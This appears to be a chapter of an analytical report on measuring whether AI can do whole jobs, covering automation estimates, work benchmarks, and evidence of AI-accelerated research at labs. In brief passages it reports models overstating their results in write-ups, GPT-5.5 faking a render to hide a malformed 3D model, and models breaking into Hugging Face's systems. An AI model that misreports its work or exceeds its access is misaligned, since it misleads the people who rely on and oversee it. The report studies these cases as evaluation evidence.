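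Expert trials are harder to run because experts are scarce and differ widely in skill. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing each expert's work on one task with AI to their work on a similar task without it, with half of the experts using AI first. Many experts would complete the task either way, so the useful measures would be the time they saved and the mistakes they avoided.

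## From tasks to whole jobs

The biology trials gave people set tasks and a deadline. A claim that AI can do a whole job covers much more than such tasks, and economists were arguing about how to support such claims before today's AI systems existed.

### How 47% became 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on these labels to predict the risk from nine features of an occupation, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs, and used the model to score 702 occupations. They counted every worker in an occupation as being at high risk if its probability of automation was above 70%.

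*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) changed the unit of analysis from the occupation to the individual worker. People with the same job title do different things, and even high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate. The paper used a survey in which workers described what they did, and estimated that 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria, with the US also at 9%.

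Suppose 100 bookkeepers have an average automation risk of 80%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high risk because it applies the group's average to each member. But perhaps 40 of them spend much of the week advising clients and have a risk of 60%, while the other 60 have a risk of about 93%. If each bookkeeper were scored individually, only those 60 would be above the cutoff for high risk.

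Scoring individuals could also have raised the estimate, because an occupation with an average risk of 60% may include some workers above 70%. The estimate fell mainly because many workers in high-risk occupations did some work that was hard to automate, which moved them from well above the cutoff to below it. A later OECD study shows how much the estimate depends on that cutoff. According to a summary by the Center for Jobs, the study also looked at the tasks within each job and found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation. Another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%, so a 50% cutoff would have given a total of 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure, although for a different set of countries.

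These studies inferred what machines could do from descriptions of work, without testing any machine, so an occupation's score was not evidence that any system had done the job.

### What a list of tasks leaves out

Arntz and colleagues described jobs more accurately than Frey and Osborne did, but even a perfect list of tasks leaves out part of the job. Like the security engineer in the earlier example, most people also have to decide what needs doing, notice problems nobody assigned to them, get others to cooperate, and take responsibility for the results.

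Someone who turns a job into a test has to do much of this work in advance. For an accounting task such as "reconcile these accounts," they have already decided that the accounts need reconciling and found the right files. The test ends when the accounts balance, so a mistake that the tax authority would have found two years later doesn't affect the model's score.

### Testing deliverables and complete projects

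Two benchmarks from October 2025 test AI systems on paid work instead of inferring their abilities from job descriptions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) scores models on single professional deliverables, such as a price quote for a medical equipment buyer. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their work in 44 occupations. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's deliverable with a human professional's without being told which is which. In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. GPT-5 scored 39%.

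The other benchmark tests AI systems on whole freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 past projects, mostly from the platform Upwork, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One project asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, though the median was 11.5 hours. Three human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects.

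OpenAI's models allow the closest comparison between the two benchmarks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the GDPval score for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the score for GPT-5.5. The project scores come from the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard published by Scale Labs, which runs the human judging.

| Model | Released | GDPval: as good as or better than a professional | Remote Labor Index: projects completed |
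|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 85% | 6.3% |

The match is imperfect because GPT-5.2 ran at its highest effort setting on GDPval but at medium effort on the freelance projects. Conditions on the freelance test also improved. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 6.3% may therefore reflect better elicitation rather than a better model.

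Scores on the freelance projects have since risen quickly. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% (51 of 240 projects) and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% (50 projects). GDPval has no matching score for Astra because the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omit the benchmark. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs newer models on GDPval's public tasks, but it compares them with one another rather than with people, so its scores can't be converted into the percentages in the table.

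### Why the two scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored 85% on single deliverables and 6.3% on complete projects. The gap may partly reflect the difficulty of completing whole projects, but the benchmarks also cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. The freelance projects are mostly design, video, audio and 3D work, because the researchers needed results that judges could inspect on a web page. Models were generally weaker at this sort of work, whether or not it was part of a larger project.

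Project length is a less likely explanation. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer. But on the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with human working time. Models could finish some digital art that would take a person hours, yet failed to transcribe music that a skilled musician could write down quickly. Because success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, a time horizon can't summarize performance on them.

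The failures give some evidence that combining several pieces of work adds difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies between files in about 15% of the AI systems' submissions, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. This kind of failure occurs only when separate pieces have to fit together. But the most common problem, in 46% of submissions, was poor quality, which could ruin a single drawing just as easily. To measure the effect of completeness alone, testers would have to split the same projects into separate deliverables and score the same models on the whole and split versions.

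Neither benchmark tests a whole role. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required teamwork or client contact, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimization. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. These exclusions make fair scoring possible, but they remove much of what distinguishes a job from a series of assignments. A model could therefore score 100% on both benchmarks without being able to manage a client for a month.

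Patwardhan and colleagues did test one missing part on a small scale. They cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may handle this better. A separate benchmark from Scale Labs tests whether AI agents recognize that information is missing and ask a useful question about it. In October, GPT-6 Astra scored about 65 on it and the leading model about 80. Even in this benchmark, the testers have decided in advance that something is missing, whereas an employee may have no reason to suspect it.

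### Three ways to turn task scores into a claim about a job

Evaluators who have only task scores need a rule for combining them. In the invented example below, a security analyst has five duties in a 40-hour week, and a model can do the first four.

| Duty | Hours a week | Can the model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read reports of new software flaws | 4 | Yes |
| Write repairs | 10 | Yes |
| Test the repairs | 6 | Yes |
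| Document the changes | 4 | Yes |
| Agree with other teams on what to repair and when | 16 | No |

The model can do 80% of the job if we count tasks, but 60% if we count time, because the duty it can't do takes up two-fifths of the week. Under the weakest-link rule, it can't do the job at all, because no repair goes ahead without agreement.

Counting tasks is the least reliable method, because the result depends on how someone divided the job into tasks. Splitting the last duty into "agree on priorities" and "agree on dates" would reduce the model's share from 80% to 67% without changing the work, while the share of time would remain 60%. But a duty's importance may have little to do with how long it takes, as when a surgeon decides which kidney to remove.

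In a weakest-link model, output depends on the slowest or worst part of the work:

Y = min(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

Y is the output of the whole job, each y is the output that one duty could support, and Y can be no larger than the smallest y. If the analyst's company can write 500 repairs a month but teams agree to install only 20, it installs 20. A model that lets the company write 5,000 would not increase the number installed. This rule is too strict if the duties are only loosely connected. For example, an AI system that can mark homework but not run a class can still do a teacher's marking.

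The choice of rule also affects how suddenly a job seems to become automatable. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) analyzed more than 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. Under the share-of-tasks rule, jobs would therefore become steadily more automatable. Under the weakest-link rule, the same progress could leave a job unautomatable for years, until AI became able to perform the last duty. The study covered only tasks that a language model could address in text, so it doesn't measure how quickly AI is improving at the remaining duties.

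### How much faster the job gets

A model that can't do a whole job may still greatly speed it up. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made an argument in 1967 about the limits of faster computers that also applies to jobs. If a share f of the original working time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose an AI system instantly completes work that used to take 36 hours of a 40-hour week, so f is 0.9 and f/s falls to zero. The person still has to do four hours of work for each week's worth of output, so the job gets only ten times faster. The table gives the speed-up for different values.

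| How much faster the AI's part becomes | AI's part was 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| Instant | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Once the AI's part of the job is fast, speeding it up further adds little compared with expanding the share of the work it can do. The formula uses the share of time, not the share of tasks. The security analyst's model can do four out of five duties, but those duties take 60% of the week, so even doing them instantly would make the job only 2.5 times faster. Using the share of tasks would wrongly give a fivefold speed-up.

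GDPval shows how a huge speed-up can almost disappear once people check the work. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times faster than professionals did. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the expected time T if a professional reviews the model's work and does the task from scratch when it isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

The model takes about 4.5 minutes to do the task, and the professional takes 109 minutes to review the result. The work is good enough 39% of the time. Otherwise, the professional does the task without AI, which takes 404 minutes. The total averages about 360 minutes, so the professional works only 1.12 times faster with the model. With GPT-4o, an older model that succeeded 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been slower than without AI.

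If the other times stayed the same, GPT-5.5's success rate of 85% would raise the speed-up to about 2.3. A perfect success rate would raise it only to about 3.6, because the review would still take 109 minutes. These figures are somewhat pessimistic. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable but weaker than the professional's, so a real user could improve many of them instead of starting again. The calculation also includes time for reviewing the model's work but not the professional's.

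Replacing the human reviewer with software would remove much of this limit, but the software has to be reliable. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on the freelance projects accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and a judge would have had to open the 3D file to see that the actual model was malformed.

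### Reorganizing the work

Amdahl's limit assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, but a company can change it. Suppose the person's four remaining hours all go to checking the AI's work, and the company decides to check only one deliverable in 20. Human time falls to 12 minutes for a week's output, and the possible speed-up rises from tenfold to 200-fold. The company then has to accept the mistakes that nobody catches. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and few hospitals would accept that risk to reduce checking.

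Work often changes this way when a machine can do only part of a job. A self-checkout till can't do everything a cashier does, so shops had customers scan their own groceries. Brand and Burnham expect high benchmark scores to have a similar effect on office work, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Freelance work shows early signs of change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found clients combining tasks in new ways as AI use grew. However, AI-related projects also had larger budgets and took more hours, so the study is better evidence that jobs are changing than that AI is taking them over.

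Mazeika and colleagues argue that people may not keep the new duties for long either. When electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, those people could move to work that a calculator couldn't do, but an AI system with general skills might learn the new work too. This argument depends on the system having general skills, and a high score on a fixed set of projects is only partial evidence of that.

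Whether a model can fill a human role can be the wrong test for dangerous capabilities, because attackers can reorganize their work around the model. A model that negotiates badly would fail a test of an extortion gang member's whole role. But a gang whose model breaks into networks cheaply could attack thousands of small companies, demand the same fixed sum from each and never negotiate. The gang also has less need to check the model's work, since it may lose very little from one failed attack. The review time that limits the speed-up in an accounting firm might hardly slow the gang down.

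Reorganization also has limits. Attacking thousands of companies is more likely to alert defenders than attacking five, and collecting thousands of payments gives the police more to trace. Some steps, such as growing a virus in a laboratory, have no convenient substitute. Patwardhan and colleagues note that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy, partly because organizations had to change their procedures. A small criminal group could probably change faster than a hospital or a bank, but an evaluator who expects this should describe the new arrangement in enough detail for someone to test it.

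Evaluators still need to test the whole role when the claim is that AI can replace the people in it, as in some companies' thresholds for AI research. When the claim is about harm, an AI's failure at one of the role's duties is reassuring only if no other combination of people and AI could cause the same harm.

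## Judging whether AI can do the job of an AI researcher

Several company thresholds concern the job of an AI researcher, and evaluators have probably tested AI on this job at more levels than any other. By late 2026 they had results for individual tasks, complete projects and the pace of progress at whole companies. These results look contradictory at first. In the summer, experts rejected two research papers by AI agents, but in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

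OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's own staff, divides AI research into six kinds of work: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results, and communicating them. OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into these categories. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. This is a rough measure, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while a data-processing program may take thousands of lines. However, OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

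### Tasks that researchers choose to delegate

In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern." Although the name refers to a role, OpenAI defines it by tasks, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition even if a person chooses every task and steps in when the system goes wrong. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed had needed at least one human intervention.

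In November, OpenAI published the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without any intervention, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Any overall success rate therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind researchers assign.

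OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If routine tasks go from 22% of what researchers delegate to 60%, the success rate goes from 23% to 46%. But researchers may also hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. This second bias seems more likely, because OpenAI's September post reported that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this bias, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

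Selection also limits what the 46% shows about the rest of a researcher's work. If researchers delegate 40 of every 100 tasks that take two to four hours, agents complete about 18 of those 40 unaided. Agents might complete none or all of the other 60, so their success rate on all 100 could be anywhere from 18% to 78%. It is probably below 46%, because people tend to keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail. To measure this rate, OpenAI could give agents a random sample of all its researchers' tasks, including those they would normally do themselves.

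METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided selection effects by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success.

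### Choosing which experiments to run

A researcher who never writes code can still be valuable for knowing which experiment to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from coding. The model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include training a language model from scratch and selecting its training data. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or after 120 hours in total.

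Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, at least two per task, and compared each model with the best expert attempt. Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

M = C_expert / C_model

Each C is the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier M is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, mostly because of the expert's pay.

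The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But their final scores relative to the experts', which don't account for speed, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right, even though they come from the same runs. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 10 points to a score, and the expert finishes with 100. A model that finishes with 110 must have reached 100 in half the time, so its multiplier is 2. One that finishes with 120 reached 100 in a quarter of the time, so its multiplier is 4. A modest improvement in results can therefore look like a large gain in efficiency. The multiplier is better for judging how much research a company could do with its existing chips, and the final score is better for judging how good that research would be.

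The study also includes a rare check on whether isolating a skill changes the result. Claude Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it both chose the experiments and did the coding, and 0.84 when two agents split that work. The margin of error is wide, but there is no evidence that splitting the work distorted the results on these tasks.

Removing the scoring program had a larger effect. Real researchers often have to work out whether they are making progress, so Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to hide the scoring method. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance, whereas the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than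 that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found none with a genuinely new structural component, but none of the human experts' submissions had one either. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed part of a method. Good researchers apparently had little need to invent anything on these tasks, at least within 40 hours of computing time, so the result doesn't show that models can't invent.

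### Problems without a ready-made score

TasteVal always gives the model a research problem. METR's November update of its capability tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks with less guidance. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same update estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for tasks with checkable answers. A model can therefore finish a day's work on a problem someone else has defined and still be bad at finding one worth solving.

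The significance of the complete failure on evaluation design depends on how demanding the judges were. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living and might reject most proposals from human colleagues too. However, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar weakness when comparing models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

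Some research problems have a clear score but no known solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, October 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a manager who read nothing else would have been misled.

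This is consistent with TasteVal, where combining known ideas was enough to match the experts, but it suggests that a high compute multiplier is weak evidence of an ability to invent. Epoch AI's test is limited because it covers only one human invention, and some inventions are much harder to find than others. Such tests also go out of date quickly. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results can't show whether they would have invented it.

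### Two complete research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole projects. The research questions came from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading AI conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. One received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

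The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most faults in their computing environment without help, although nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. People stepped in to fix a bug in the supporting software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite.

The agents' initial hypotheses were also good, and the graders noted that these resembled their own early ideas. A test that scored only the hypotheses, or only the code, would have given an encouraging result. The projects failed at the steps in between, because the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned the most ambitious ideas within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course after that. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished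 with more than half of their model budget unspent.

AI reviewers that the agents consulted found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents needed to redesign the experiments in response, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. Finding those faults doesn't establish that AI can review research well, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects every paper regardless of quality would also have been right to reject them.

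Two rejections are a small sample, since a system that produced acceptable papers 75% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. But the scores were far below the standard for acceptance, and the agents went wrong in similar ways on both questions. GPT-5.6 Sol also went wrong in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions with different supporting software. The study is good evidence that these agents could not do this kind of project reliably. It is weaker evidence about how they compare with people, because the original authors had worked on their questions for months and no human team attempted them in six days. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

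### Measures of whole companies

Companies have better access than outsiders to evidence about the whole job, but most of the figures they publish describe only part of it. The table combines OpenAI's September post with three other sources. Anthropic's code figures come from a securities filing, as reported in Infobae's October 2026 article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, and its estimate of AI-led research comes from its own September post. Google DeepMind's figures come from Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

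| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of code contributions that Claude wrote in September | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | Daily code per engineer in the third quarter, compared with 2024 | Over 45 times as much |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude led in August | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time for each day of human work in mid-August | 3.1 days |
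| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of its internal index of model capability | Steady |

Anthropic's 90% and 26% figures are compatible because a model can write nearly all the code for a project whose goal and design came from a person. Such a project would count toward the first figure but not the second. The 26% figure is more relevant to a claim about the researcher's role, but it is less certain, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work. A rater that credits Claude with leading a project whenever Claude wrote the plan will produce a higher figure than one that bases credit on who decided the project was worth doing.

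Google DeepMind's 88% is compatible with Anthropic's 90% for a similar reason. AI also wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, and a person can steer a code change without typing any of the code.

The 45-fold rise in code does not imply a 45-fold rise in research. The forum discussion of a model by Kwa, a METR researcher, includes an argument for why. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each project needs a fixed amount of both. If coding becomes instant, they can spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so they would write only twice as much code. A much larger rise implies that each project now uses far more code, perhaps because researchers try more variations or build tools they would once have gone without. Some of the extra code is surely useful, but the line count doesn't measure how much. One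 commenter said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

Staff surveys are another source of evidence. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's median researcher said in November that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If people mean this literally, 60 researchers with agents get as much done as 100 without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But nobody had to make the trade, and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

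Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, and attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. In late November, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. These statements are harder to reconcile than the figures for code. Both could be true if progress would otherwise have slowed, as in the earlier example of a chip shortage. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right without a published estimate of what would have happened without AI.

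### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement of a company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number.

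Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

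*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and that they guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of it. On METR's central estimate, progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate, and AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's contribution, progress would have run at about 1.18 times the old rate. AI would therefore have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9/1.18), which is less than a doubling. The same calculation with the upper end of METR's interval gives about 2.1.

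Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could at least state that its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but much of the public's confidence in the result still has to rest on METR's reputation and its account of the process.

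The estimate applies to well-specified tasks because the index measures those. Epoch AI separately found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because software can check answers automatically. METR's finding is compatible with slow progress in choosing research problems, since none of the evidence for the doubling comes from tests of that skill.

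### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace its whole research staff or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. In a report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

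The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure here. The public statement was arguably consistent with the private estimate, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

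On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies to acceleration that the company either observes or expects.

Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast. It doesn't imply that Claude can replace Anthropic's researchers, or that AI had already doubled the company's progress. Relying on a forecast is sensible for a threshold meant to give warning, since a doubling may be clear only months after it starts. But it also makes the claim harder to test. If progress doesn't accelerate further, the forecast may have been wrong, or a chip shortage or the safeguards themselves may have slowed the company down.

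### Faster progress without an automated researcher

AI could double the pace of progress without doing anyone's whole job. By Amdahl's formula, if AI instantly did half of every researcher's work, the researchers could produce twice as much, and the company would still need all of them for the other half. Conversely, fully automated researchers might speed up progress only a little if they had to wait for the same limited supply of chips.

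The rejected papers and METR's estimate are therefore evidence about different questions, and what they imply together depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know. If most progress comes from thousands of small improvements to measurable scores, the skills that TasteVal measures may be nearly all a company needs, and progress could keep accelerating even while agents write papers that experts reject. If progress depends instead on occasional inventions like the one in Epoch AI's test, the current acceleration could fade once agents have exhausted the known ideas. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favors the first possibility, at least in the short run.

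Which unit matters also depends on the danger. Faster progress gives governments and companies less time to prepare for new capabilities, whoever does the research. Automating the role could mean that fewer people understand the work or can stop it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes tracking the extent of automation, the rate of progress and human oversight separately. Its 14 suggested measures include how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. No single measure is sufficient. If headcount falls, for example, the company may have automated some jobs or run short of money. Automation becomes the more likely explanation if researchers also spend much less time deciding what to work on while AI makes more of the important decisions.

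An evaluator who looks only for a fully automated researcher may miss a substantial acceleration in AI research before full automation. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's argument overlooked this possibility. METR also criticized the small sample and coarse questions of the staff survey Anthropic had relied on, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

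## Designing tests at several levels and writing the conclusion

The evidence about AI researchers came from separate studies with different models, tools and tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from testing at different levels. Evaluators can avoid this problem by planning tests at several levels together and giving the same model the same resources at each level.

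### Which evidence to collect first

An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide whether to start with separate tasks, full runs or evidence from real use.

The case for testing tasks separately is that many threats depend on one scarce skill. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing the skills that hold attackers back, make up the hardest part of their work, or let them attack on a larger scale. For the power plant insider, they suggest treating the model as dangerous if it can write code that moves through the network and causes damage at least 10% of the time. Evaluators can repeat such a test cheaply, and if the model passes, the developer knows which skill needs safeguards. But if the evaluators picked the wrong bottleneck, the result may be irrelevant.

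Gekker and colleagues' company, now called Irregular, later argued in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* for testing whole attacks, because real operations chain many tasks together. At the time, some models scored close to the maximum on its hard separate tasks, but none had solved any of its multi-stage scenarios. Full runs also test skills that nobody thought to list, but a failed run often doesn't reveal which skill was missing. Even these tests become too easy as models improve. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of Irregular's ten scenarios, and AISI's hardest network was solved the first time AISI used it, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

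Evidence from real use doesn't depend on how closely a test resembles reality. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, they showed they could get past defenses that no tester had built. But such evidence often arrives only after someone has been harmed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that releasing a high-stakes system to find out whether it is safe "simply relocates the cost of uncertainty." A lack of attacks is also weak evidence that a model can't carry them out.

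While a model fails nearly every full workflow, it is better to start by testing separate tasks. Once the model completes even one full workflow, most of the budget should go to running more of them. Evidence from real use can then show whether both kinds of test missed something.

### Keeping the levels comparable

The software that lets a model use tools can affect results as much as the model does. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks to measure how stable rankings are. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, rankings of complete systems (a model plus its supporting software) scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, partly because some software suits one model better than another. If testers use one program for separate tasks and another for full runs, they can't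 tell whether a gap in results comes from the difference in the work or in the software.

The test set should also stay the same when models are compared. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on real software and hardware, or 10%. On the version of the test that Irregular later used for GPT-6 Astra, Sol solved 34 of 226, or 15%, and Astra solved 86, or 38%. Astra's solve rate was about 2.5 times Sol's on the same test, but would look almost four times as high to someone who compared the two original reports.

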